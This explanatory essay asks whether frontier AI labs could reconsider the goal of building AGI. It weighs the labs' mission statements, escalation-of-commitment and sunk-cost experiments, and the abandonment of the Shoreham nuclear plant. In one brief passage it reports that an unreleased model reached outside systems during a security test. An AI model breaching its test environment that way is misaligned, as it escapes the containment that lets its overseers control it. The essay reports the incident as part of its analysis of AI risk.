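# Can frontier AI labs reconsider the goal of building superhuman general AI?

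## What it would mean for an AI lab to reconsider its goal

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. All four want to build AI well beyond today's systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary a good deal. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at that work. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction, yet their companies have continued to build it. Whether such a company can reconsider the goal itself if the evidence of danger gets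 worse depends as much on how the company works as on the technology.

### The goals as the labs state them

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), says the company's mission is to ensure "that AGI benefits all of humanity" and its goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people ...". He does not define AGI there, but OpenAI's 2018 charter described it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

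Anthropic's mission statement does not use the term AGI. In *Claude’s Constitution*, the document on how the company wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write of ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". The mission line in Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI*, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is even less specific. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind says the technology is ultimately heading toward AGI. In August 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, made the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis chief scientist to intensify its focus on AGI, according to Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026). Meta is the bluntest of the four. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from the same month, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes the company as building "personal superintelligence for everyone".

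Aguirre says that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were founded specifically to develop AGI, and that Meta and Microsoft later adopted much the same goal. This is clearly true of DeepMind, which started in 2010 to build general AI systems. Google Brain, which later merged with DeepMind, began in 2011 with the more modest aim of finding out what AI could do for Google's products. Meta was an established social media company when it announced plans to develop AGI. It raised its aim to superintelligence in July 2025, when Zuckerberg presented the new Meta Superintelligence Labs in an Instagram video (Fortune, 2025).

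Anthropic says it was founded out of a belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, and a lack of confidence that this would go well. Askell and Carlsmith describe building the technology as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have labs that care about safety among the leaders. Read literally, Anthropic's mission does not oblige it to build anything, and OpenAI's charter likewise allows the company to fulfil its mission by helping someone else get to AGI. In practice, both companies treat building as indispensable, and Askell and Carlsmith call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission.

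This history affects what a change of goal would involve for each lab. Meta could stop pursuing superintelligence and still have its social networks. OpenAI would still have ChatGPT, but it would need a new mission statement.

### Five degrees of revision

A lab that takes new evidence seriously can change course by very different amounts. From the smallest to the largest:

1. It delays the release of a model.
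2. It pauses training.
3. It accepts a limit on capability and builds nothing beyond it.
4. It exchanges the goal for a narrower one, such as powerful tools in place of autonomous general AI.
5. It gives the goal up.

A lab can delay a model or pause its training without reconsidering its goal. Managers who hold back a model are asking whether it is ready, and managers who halt a training run are asking whether the work can safely continue yet. Both questions assume that the goal stays the same. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a security test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause was meant to give the company time to strengthen its safeguards.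 In April, Altman had said he expected periods in which labs and governments would have to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", which assumes that the work will continue. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up, also leaves the goal unchanged. A pause gives people time to ask whether they should continue at all, but it doesn't show that they have asked.

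It is less clear whether a capability limit counts as reconsidering the goal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that the company should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop successively more capable AI on their own, until it can do so safely. This limit on what OpenAI may build ends as soon as someone judges the condition met. If nobody has fixed a test for "safely", such a limit works much like a long pause, whereas a permanent limit would remove part of the goal.

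Aguirre's essay argues at length for replacing the goal with a narrower one. He breaks AGI down into autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (being good at them). Many systems have one or two of these. A chess program is excellent at a single task, while the chatbots of early 2025 were general but needed constant supervision. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of top human experts, because machines could then replace people wholesale and no one could control them. He therefore wants humanity to "close the gates" to that combination and build what he calls Tool AI. These tools could be extremely capable, as long as they don't have that combination and engineers can make them as controllable as their power demands. He argues that they could still transform medicine, science and education. To enforce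 the limit, he proposes that governments track and put hard caps on the computing power used for AI, regulate systems in tiers according to risk, and impose strict liability on developers who combine all three properties. He accepts that humanity might one day choose to build something more sovereign than a tool, once it has the science and institutions for it.

The exchange is harder than it sounds. Aguirre's definition of a tool includes general-purpose AI of roughly human competence with "guaranteed control", yet he also describes AI systems as inherently unpredictable, which makes control hard to guarantee. In March 2025 he listed autonomy among the abilities that lagged, but by September 2026 Lehane reported that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. A lab that chose tools in late 2026 might well have to withdraw something it already had, whereas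 in 2025 it would mostly have had to leave something unbuilt.

None of the four labs has given up the goal. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to assist it instead. But OpenAI would still be pursuing the goal if it kept that promise, because it would be helping another project build AGI.

### Five questions to ask of any change

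Reconsideration here means a decision process in which evidence could lead a lab to change or give up its goal. The outcome doesn't show whether this process took place, because a lab could reconsider its goal and keep it, or drop it only because the money ran out. There is no established test for telling real reconsideration from the appearance of it, and the questions below are meant only for assessing the cases in the sections that follow.

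1. Was stopping a live option?
2. Did anyone name beforehand the evidence that would count?
3. Who decided, and with what stake in the answer?
4. What did the change cost?
5. Did it last?

An option is live when someone with the authority to choose it has a detailed proposal for it. If a board is choosing only between a fast and a slow route to AGI, stopping is not a live option.

Naming the evidence beforehand matters because people who are free to interpret findings afterwards can reconcile almost any finding with carrying on. A lab can take a worrying test result as evidence that its tests work, and a reassuring one as evidence that the model is safe. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post, asks labs to state publicly that AGI could cause extinction, why they are building it anyway, and what observations would make them strongly consider stopping. The reasons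 might be fear of a less careful rival, or of China, or the need to experiment on large models to learn how to control larger ones. Anthropic's calculated bet meets part of this request. It rests on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, which could turn out to be false, but in stating the bet Askell and Carlsmith mention no observation that would show the premise to be false.

One reader of the post objected that a lab that admitted to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might lose customers to a lab that admitted nothing. Another replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already publicly put the chance at around 25%, with no significant loss of business that they knew of. The reply has held up better. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that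 its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although it is still much easier for a lab to admit a risk than to say what would make it stop.

People whose shares, jobs and reputations depend on a project weigh evidence against it differently from people with no stake in it. They are often the people who understand the project best, so a stake should not disqualify anyone from helping decide whether to continue. But when everyone making the decision gains from continuing, a decision to continue is poor evidence that they had an open mind.

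What a lab gives up helps to show whether it has changed its course or only its wording. OpenAI gave up little when Lehane published the limit on autonomous self-improvement because, as he writes in the same passage, such self-improvement is not happening today. The company would have to give up more later if AI became able to improve itself before it could do so safely. This is only a clue, though, because a company that drops a project which has become worthless gives up almost nothing and may still have judged well.

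Asking whether the change lasted helps avoid mistaking an interruption for a change of mind. A lab that resumed work because the evidence it had named in advance came out favourably would have done nothing wrong. It is too early to say whether anything the labs did in the autumn of 2026 will last.

### Redefining the goal instead

All of this assumes that people can tell what the goal was, which is doubtful for AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a contested term undermines the field's ability to choose good goals. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word hides disagreement about researchers' aims. Vague concepts encourage bad science. Researchers present value judgements as technical matters. They adopt goals because of incentives or luck instead of merit. Appeals to "generality"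 put off decisions that somebody will have to make. And those who set the goals leave out affected communities and other disciplines.

For a lab under pressure to revise its aims, the most useful idea in the paper is "conceptual arbitrage". When people understand a goal differently, those who build the system can act on the interpretation that suits them, and outsiders may think the system achieves something it does not. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. (Aguirre, describing what seems to be the same leak, says revenue rather than profits.) That definition is far from the one in OpenAI's charter, and a sufficiently profitable chatbot could satisfy the contract without meeting the charter's definition.

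A lab can also cut back its written goal while continuing the work. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the wording through the company's tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI had deleted nearly all of it, leaving one sentence about AGI benefiting humanity and no mention of safety. Gioino (2026) connected the deletion with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. Euronews (2026) saw a "de-emphasis" of AGI in Altman's principles of April 2026 compared with 2018. But in the same text Altman promises truly general AI to as many people as possible, and still calls for safe systems and work on alignment. The emphasis has moved from building AGI to distributing it. Altman also writes that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions, and promises openness about changes to its operating principles. His example is giving up some of users' freedom for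 more resilience against new risks, and he does not discuss whether to build AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the reply that the field simply needs a better definition of AGI. They discuss a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues to define levels of AGI, modeled on the levels of driving automation, and concede that they cannot rule out such efforts succeeding. They still prefer many specific goals to a single grand one, partly because people now attach hopes and fears to the word AGI that no definition will remove. They are concerned with poor goal-setting in research more than with catastrophe, and they address researchers, who do not control what a company's board decides.

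Aguirre responds to the same vagueness in the opposite way, by defining AGI with some care in order to forbid it. His approach seems more useful for judging whether a lab has reconsidered its goal, even though he grants that his categories are points on a continuum. Outsiders with enough access could check whether a company has stopped combining autonomy, generality and high competence, but it is much less clear how they would check whether it has stopped treating AGI as its north star.

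### Where people disagree

The most pessimistic view is that labs cannot reconsider because too much money is at stake and they have too many rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) does not claim this about labs in general, but his reading of the company's filing lends it support. By his account, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and has built its business plan around recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its competitors.

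OpenAI would answer that it already revises its course. Lehane writes that the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as it has before. He also writes that it reconsidered some state bills after the recent jump in capabilities, and now supports them after earlier declining to endorse them. These are real changes to how and when OpenAI builds, but they leave open whether it would ever reconsider building AGI.

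Others would take the decision away from the labs. Aguirre wants governments to make it, and the labs partly agree. Altman writes that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone, and Lehane asks for shared public standards on when development should slow or stop. Zuckerberg sees little reason to reconsider the goal. He says he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He thinks the danger is that only a few people or institutions will hold superintelligence, and he proposes giving it to everyone.

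## Experiments on investing more in a failing project

Since the 1970s, psychologists and management researchers have tested how having a stake in a project affects people's judgement of it. In most of these experiments, volunteers play an executive who learns that a project is going badly and has to decide whether to put more money into it. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Managers now commonly talk about the idea, but some of the best-known findings behind it have not held up well, and the experiments apply only partly to AI labs.

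### Staw's two rounds of funding

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw started this line of research with *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). In his experiment, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois each read about a company with falling earnings whose directors wanted to put an extra $10 million into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students picked the division themselves and wrote a short justification, while others read that another financial officer had already picked it.

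Staw then showed the students how the two divisions had done over the following five years. Some students saw that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and the rest saw the reverse. Every student then split another $20 million between the divisions as they liked. Staw measured how much of it went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

Students gave more to a division they had picked themselves than to one they had inherited, though who made the first decision should not have mattered if they were considering only the two divisions' prospects. They also gave more to a division that had done badly than to one that had done well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) puts each difference at about half a standard deviation. Students gave the most when they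 had themselves picked a division that then did badly. This last result made the study famous, though it was statistically the weakest of the three (F(1,235) = 5.56, p = .019, against F values of 14.40 for responsibility and 17.93 for results).

Staw explained this as self-justification. Students who had chosen the division themselves, rather than inheriting the decision, would be admitting a bad choice if they abandoned it. Giving it more money let them put off that admission, and they might still turn out to be right.

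Another possible explanation is that the students who chose a division themselves gave it more money because they still thought it was better. A student who picked consumer products presumably had some reason to prefer it, while many of those who inherited that choice would have chosen differently. However, such a preference should raise allocations about as much after good results as after bad ones, and in Staw's data responsibility made more difference after bad results. The case for self-justification therefore depends heavily on this one modest interaction between responsibility and results.

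### What happened when others repeated it

Dhanda and colleagues ran Staw's procedure again with 400 people recruited online, using the same materials or very close copies. These are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that participants gave to the division funded in the first round:

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Division then did well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
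| Division then did badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

As in 1976, people gave more to a division they had chosen. But they gave less to a division that had done badly, the opposite of what Staw found, and the interaction between responsibility and results was not significant (p = .273). Even people who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the money. They gave it $1.42 million more than people who had inherited it, but Dhanda and colleagues do not list this among the significant pairwise differences. When the division had done well, people who had chosen it gave it $2.47 million more than people who had inherited it. This looks more like people sticking with what they already preferred than defending a mistake.

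Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found even less. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever product was doing better, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice (p = .828). They describe this preference as consistent with Staw, but according to Dhanda and colleagues, Staw's students tended to favour the less successful option. They also left out the written justification because they thought it made the comparison less clear. If defending a choice in writing helps make people feel responsible for it, leaving it out could have weakened the effect.

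The earlier record is mixed too. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) used only the condition in which Staw had seen the most escalation and observed none. Białek and colleagues list one study that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, another that did not find it in marketing, and a third that found it among German but not Chinese participants. Dhanda and colleagues also tried to repeat a study of a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. They could not reproduce its finding that people persist more when they are responsible for the bet, or when they know they will learn how it would have ended.

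So it is doubtful that bad news makes people invest more in a project they were responsible for choosing. One of the two large replications supported the more modest claim that people favour a course they chose themselves, but the other did not.

### What past spending should count for

A sunk cost is spent money that nobody can recover. Suppose a company has spent 80 on a project and needs another 30 to finish it. Suppose also that the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their likelihood, is first 20 and then 40.

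| Expected return | Result if the company stops | Result if it finishes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −80 | −80 − 30 + 20 = −90 | Stop, by 10 |
| 40 | −80 | −80 − 30 + 40 = −70 | Finish, by 10 |

The company has spent the 80 whether it finishes or stops, so the answers would be the same if it had spent 800. It should finish if the return still to come exceeds the 30 it still has to pay, and the answer changes here only because the return does. In the second case the company is right to finish, even though it loses 70 on the project as a whole and should never have started it.

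Some of what a company has spent may be recoverable, however, and that part is not sunk. If the company could stop and sell its equipment for 15, it would end up at −65, and stopping would beat finishing even if finishing returned 40. Similarly, any part of Anthropic's huge commitments to computing power that it could cancel or resell counts in favour of stopping, while the part it could not escape is irrelevant to the decision. Large commitments may explain why a lab feels unable to change course, but they are not automatically a reason to continue.

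### Why people count it anyway

The psychologists Arkes and Blumer published the standard experiment on sunk costs in 1985. They asked some participants whether to spend more on a research and development project already under way, and others whether to spend the same amount to start the same project. People were more willing to continue than to start. They also asked people to imagine that they had paid for two ski trips at different prices and then found that both fell on the same weekend. Participants were told they would enjoy the cheaper trip more, but the extra money spent on the other made them significantly more likely to choose it. Self-justification explains the ski-trip result less easily, because nobody has a failed project to defend. People may simply dislike waste.

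Another explanation is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. An executive whose reference point is the start of the project already sees a large loss, so losing a little more hardly hurts, and a chance of breaking even is very attractive.

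Suppose the project in the example above has a 2 in 11 chance of returning 110 and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 20, so spending another 30 is a bad bet. Suppose also that the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, a simple curve of roughly the right shape. Stopping means a certain loss of 80, with a felt value of −√80, or about −8.9. Continuing means a 9 in 11 chance of losing 110 and a 2 in 11 chance of breaking even, with a felt value of 9/11 × −√110, or about −8.6. Continuing therefore feels slightly better, although it costs the company another 10 on average. A newcomer who counts only from today sees a 9 in 11 chance of losing 30 and a 2 in 11 chance of gaining 80. If the same curve applies to gains, that bet has a felt value of about −2.9, so the newcomer declines. The two choose differently only because they start counting from different points,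 and neither needs to be vain or dishonest.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 effect sizes from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that the sunk-cost effect exists. The size of the effect, and the influences on it, differed between decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. The effect was strongest among young people and students, who also make up much of the experimental evidence, so a middle-aged executive may be less prone to it than these experiments suggest. But the meta-analysis found no support for the idea that training in economics reduces the effect.

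Results from outside the questionnaire are less consistent, though they show that the sunk cost effect is real. Among the studies Roth and colleagues review, diners who paid full price for a pizza buffet ate more slices than those who paid half. But a large field experiment in Zambia found no sign that households used a water purifier more when they had paid more for it. Most players of a computer treasure hunt ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Most swapped, but 23% kept the worse ticket, and people's general tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of this.

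### The pull of a nearly finished project

In one version of Arkes and Blumer's research project scenario, participants had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget and the project was 90% complete. They might have wanted to continue because of the money already spent or because the project was nearly finished. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these motives, a flaw that bears directly on AGI. Conlon and Garland (1993) tried to separate them in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*.

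In one experiment, 582 business students played the president of a company developing a sonar-scrambling material for submarines, with a budget of $10 million. Some students learned that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and others learned nothing about spending. Independently of this, some heard from the engineers that the project was 10%, 50% or 90% complete, and others heard nothing about progress. A competitor had just released a product that was either better or worse than theirs. The students then gave the probability that they would authorise the next $1 million.

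Progress moved their answers and spending did not. The average probability rose from 60% when the project was 10% complete to 64% at the halfway point and 72% at 90%. Across the three levels of spending it was 62%, 68% and 65%, with no significant difference. In this design, though, students who had spent more also had less left in the budget. Conlon and Garland therefore ran a second experiment with 226 students, in which those who knew their budget always had $9 million left. The gap between 10% and 90% complete widened:

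| Already spent | Project 10% complete | Project 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

*Too Close to Quit* (1998), a follow-up covering experienced bank managers as well as students, reports a similar result, with overwhelming support for the importance of completion and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. Including managers makes it harder to dismiss the result as something only undergraduates do.

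Conlon and Garland suspect that finishing has replaced making money as the goal. People want a goal more as they get closer to it, so a project that began as a way to make a profit can become something they want to complete for its own sake. But participants may have reasonably assumed that a project 90% complete needed little more money, and in the worked example a low remaining cost is a good reason to continue. Participants answered questions about the next million without being told the full cost of finishing, so the experiments cannot fully separate a desire to finish from a sensible guess that finishing would cost little.

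Being close to finishing a project may also affect how people handle bad news. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, students whose project was 90% complete rated the competitor as less of a threat than students whose project was 10% complete, though the difference was not significant in the second experiment. *The Consequences of Completion*, which draws on three studies, links being near completion to a willingness to hide negative information about a project. If the same thing happens in AI companies, the staff closest to a milestone would be less reliable sources on its dangers.

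Disagreement over what counts as AGI does not protect a lab from the temptation to keep investing in a project because it seems nearly finished. The students in these experiments responded to a number someone gave them, and a lab's leaders can believe they are close to finishing without any agreed measure of progress.

### Persistence that is not a mistake

Calling a decision to invest more "escalation" assumes that the project was failing and that the people in charge could tell. Michael Bowen has made this objection since his dissertation, *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* (1987). Executives seldom get clear evidence either way. Early losses may mean that a product is hopeless or only that it needs more time, so investing more may be a reasonable bet that looks foolish only afterwards.

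To illustrate the objection with the worked example, suppose the executives do not know whether the return will be 20 or 40. If p is the probability that it is 40, the expected return is 20 + 20p, and finishing is worth the remaining 30 only if p is above one half. An executive who puts p at 0.6 expects 32 and continues, while a colleague who puts it at 0.4 expects 28 and stops. Both have ignored the 80 already spent, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If the return turns out to be 20, an outsider who knows the outcome can easily accuse the first executive of throwing good money after bad.

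Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested the idea by giving participants several chances to spend money on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback. In the second phase, everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending. Conlon and Garland likewise point to earlier studies in which people withdrew sensibly when results fell far short of the goal or strongly suggested poor future returns. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulation in which managers invest past the point where benefits equal costs, even without making any decision error.

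The objection is a good one against anyone who infers bias from persistence alone. It also applies to Staw's scenario, where a student could reasonably think that a struggling division needed the money more. But it does not explain why, in the studies that find this difference, people given the same figures decide differently depending on who made the first choice. Ambiguous evidence also doesn't rule out self-justification. An executive may wait because waiting is reasonable or to avoid admitting a mistake, and Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's results fit both explanations. It is easier to tell which is right if the executives said beforehand what results would make them stop.

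Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) cover more than 35 years of this research in their meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, and treat escalation as having many possible causes. Roth and colleagues cite them for the view that sunk cost is only one of these causes. The experiments described here support that view. Completion effects have appeared most consistently, the sunk cost effect is real but varies between experiments, and Staw's original pattern has mostly failed to replicate.

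### When the project works and the risks grow

In the experiments, bad news meant falling profits, as in Staw's losing division, or a stronger competitor, so it was always a sign that the executives would not get what they wanted. A frontier lab's models, by contrast, keep getting better, and the bad news is that better models may be harder to control. A test in which a model breaks into outside systems is alarming, but it also shows that the model is capable, which is what the lab was trying to achieve.

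Suppose that the company in the example must spend another 30 to finish and expects a return of 40, but that finishing also creates an expected harm of 25 to people outside the company. Finishing would gain the company 10 but leave everyone taken together 15 worse off. Executives who avoid the sunk-cost fallacy by ignoring the 80 already spent will still finish if they count only the company's gains. They leave out the harm to others, and training them to ignore past spending would not make them count it.

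Some of the findings also apply to projects that are succeeding. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, students were more willing to spend when the competitor's product was worse (77% against 54%), but closeness to completion raised their willingness whether the news was good or bad. In Dhanda and colleagues' replication, responsibility had at least as large an effect after good results as after bad ones. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, reports that responsibility and bad results each contribute to escalation but neither is necessary for it. People can become attached to a project that is going well, which may make them slow to act on a danger its success creates.

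Self-justification could also matter in a lab founded to make AI safer. If evidence showed that Anthropic's calculated bet had made the danger worse, its founders would have a mistake to admit even if revenue were rising. That would make them more like the participants in Staw's experiment than lab leaders who care mainly about the product are. Nobody has tested this, though, and Staw's finding has a shaky record, which is a reason not to rely on the comparison.

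All of these experiments also ask one person to decide about imaginary money. Conlon and Garland admit that their students probably felt little involvement, which may be why telling them they had made the first investment had no effect. Real executives care far more, but they also answer to boards, lenders and regulators. An organisation can also persist with a project for reasons that no single person in it holds, as the history of the Shoreham nuclear plant illustrates.

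Bowen's objection is harder to apply when the danger is a catastrophe. The evidence about AI risk is at least as ambiguous as a few years of company accounts, so a lab's decision to continue doesn't by itself show bias. But persisting is a reasonable way to learn only if people can still learn from a mistake. In Staw's scenario, the company would at worst waste another $20 million, and the managers would then read the next set of results. A lab that waits for unmistakable evidence that a system is uncontrollable may not get another chance to decide.

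## How the Shoreham nuclear plant came to be abandoned

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which supplied electricity and gas to the suburbs east of New York City, announced plans to build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, on Long Island's north shore. It finished the plant in the mid-1980s but abandoned it in 1989 without ever putting it into commercial service. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) used the case to study how a whole organisation, not just a single executive, comes to persist with a failing project. Barry Staw also ran the 1976 experiment.

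### A plant that kept getting more expensive

The first cost estimate was $75 million according to Ross and Staw, and roughly $65 million according to News 12's *Power of the People*, a local history of the plant, which also reports that the county executive called the plan a "stupendous installation". LILCO expected to open the plant by 1973. According to a letter in Newsday, it then enlarged the reactor, bought land for a second plant at Lloyd Harbor and planned two more at Jamesport, which brought criticism and delay.

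The Lloyd Harbor Study Group, which opposed the plant, won a six-month postponement of the federal hearings. The hearings opened in September 1970, and opponents used them to attract the press. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018), a history written for the American Nuclear Society, quotes LILCO's complaint that opponents spent days reading newspaper articles aloud.

The middle figures in the table below come from *Of Sinking and Escalating* (Gely, 1998), a law article. It opens with a fictional executive whose troubles Gely based on Ross and Staw's account. The figures are best read as approximations.

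| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Announcement, 1966 | Estimate of $65–75 million |
| Redesign before the hearings | Estimate of over $250 million |
| Construction permit | Over $80 million already spent |
| Seven years later | Over $2.5 billion spent |
| Abandonment, 1989 | $5.3–5.6 billion spent |

Inflation explains only a little of this increase. American consumer prices rose a bit more than threefold between 1966 and 1985, which would have turned $75 million into about $250 million.

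In a 1982 brochure that Davis summarises, LILCO blamed the plant's cost on inflation, late deliveries, high interest rates, and changing safety rules that forced it to tear out installed equipment. Interest made up over a third of the cost, and LILCO could not yet charge customers for it. Every delay therefore made the plant more expensive, even if the design stayed the same.

### The dispute over evacuation

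In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That June, according to Long Island Press, more than 600 protesters were arrested as they climbed the fence at the Shoreham plant. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that licenses reactors, required state and local governments to take part in planning evacuations around nuclear plants. This gave Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, power over the project that it had lacked when construction began.

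All the road crossings off Long Island are at its western end, so people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the reactor to escape it. In 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that a safe evacuation was impossible. State officials also refused to approve a plan, and without one the NRC would not issue a full licence.

LILCO went on to complete the plant in 1984 or 1985, depending on the account. In 1985 the NRC allowed it to run the reactor at 5% of full power. In October 1987 the NRC dropped the rule that state and local governments had to take part, so the state could no longer rely on withholding its cooperation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, this change led the state to step up its efforts to close Shoreham.

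### Why LILCO kept going

Ross and Staw sort the causes of escalation into four groups. Project causes include the expected return, the cost of closing the project and whether its setbacks look temporary. Psychological causes include self-justification and a willingness to gamble after losses. Social causes include executives' wish to save face and people's tendency to admire leaders who persist. Organisational causes build up as a company hires staff, signs contracts and gains allies for a project.

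Ross and Staw had worked out a sequence for these causes in a study of Expo 86, the Vancouver world's fair, whose budget also ran far over. According to *Escalation in major projects* (Winch, 2013), psychological causes tend to be stronger early on, while social and organisational ones grow as the company commits more money and would lose more by cancelling. Ross and Staw found support for this sequence at Shoreham.

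The early years fit easily. LILCO expected a cheap plant, and it could reasonably regard inflation and new regulations as temporary problems. But nearly all the reasons it gave in 1982 were things other people had done. Winch notes that Staw, reviewing later experiments, concluded that people escalate more when they can blame outside causes. LILCO's complaints could have this effect even if they were accurate, because managers who blame every overrun on others have little reason to question their own plan.

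Self-justification is harder to establish than social pressure, given the shaky record of Staw's experiment. LILCO had given the public a booklet of assurances about radiation and then fought its opponents for years, so dropping the plant would have meant a very public defeat.

By the 1980s the plant had become institutionalised, meaning that it was now part of the company's identity. Gely illustrates this with Staw and Ross's example of the airline Pan Am, which sold its profitable hotels and its New York headquarters building to keep flying loss-making routes. Pan Am's managers probably never considered selling the airline, because the airline was the company.

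LILCO was tied to Shoreham financially as much as emotionally. It abandoned the Jamesport plants in 1980, before building them, but it had already borrowed and spent billions on Shoreham. If the plant never opened and customers did not pay for it, the loss could ruin the company. Gely points out that a rational decision should account for the cost of closing a project, although a large closing cost also makes escalation more likely. The managers were trying to save the company, though to an outsider they might have seemed to be clinging to a bad plant.

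LILCO could not recover much by selling the plant either. According to Gely, Ross and Staw found that its salvage value was never high compared with its cost and fell to nothing after the first tests, which made the reactor radioactive.

### How New York State got the company out

In 1986 the state legislature created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA). According to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, LIPA could acquire any of LILCO's shares or assets and close Shoreham. 27east's *A Disturbing History*, a column by a longtime critic of the plant, argues that the decisive power was condemnation, or compulsory purchase. If LILCO persisted, LIPA could take over the whole company. The threat gave LILCO's executives a reason to consider closing the plant even if their opinion of it had not changed.

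The governor, Mario Cuomo, also offered them a way to survive. A threat alone might have made them fight harder. He and the company reached a first agreement in May 1988, 95 minutes after his midnight deadline, but it did not take effect. In February 1989 LILCO agreed to $400 million in refunds and rate reductions to settle a lawsuit that accused it of lying to get more money from customers for Shoreham. The suit had threatened to bankrupt the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Two weeks later Cuomo and LILCO signed a new agreement to close the plant.

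LILCO would transfer Shoreham to LIPA for $1 and be compensated through other terms of the agreement. The New York Appellate Division (1990), which reviewed the agreement, said it aimed to return LILCO to "investment-grade financial condition", meaning that cautious lenders would consider the company a safe enough borrower. The agreement noted a temporary rate increase of 5.4% and settled several lawsuits. LILCO stayed in business, and its customers bore much of the cost.

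New York's highest court upheld the agreement in 1991 in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*, but Judge Hancock dissented. He argued that the legislature had allowed LIPA to buy LILCO's property only if LIPA replaced the company and could supply cheaper power. The state had instead bought the plant and left the company in place, which was why LILCO found the agreement acceptable.

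The people making the decision had also changed. William Catacosinos, who signed for LILCO, had become chairman in 1984, long after the company chose to build Shoreham. He still pursued a licence for several years before he agreed to close the plant, so a new chairman was not enough to stop the project, although the laboratory findings might suggest that a newcomer would find it easier to stop. By 1989 the decision also involved the governor, the state commission that set electricity rates, and LILCO's shareholders, who approved the agreement in June.

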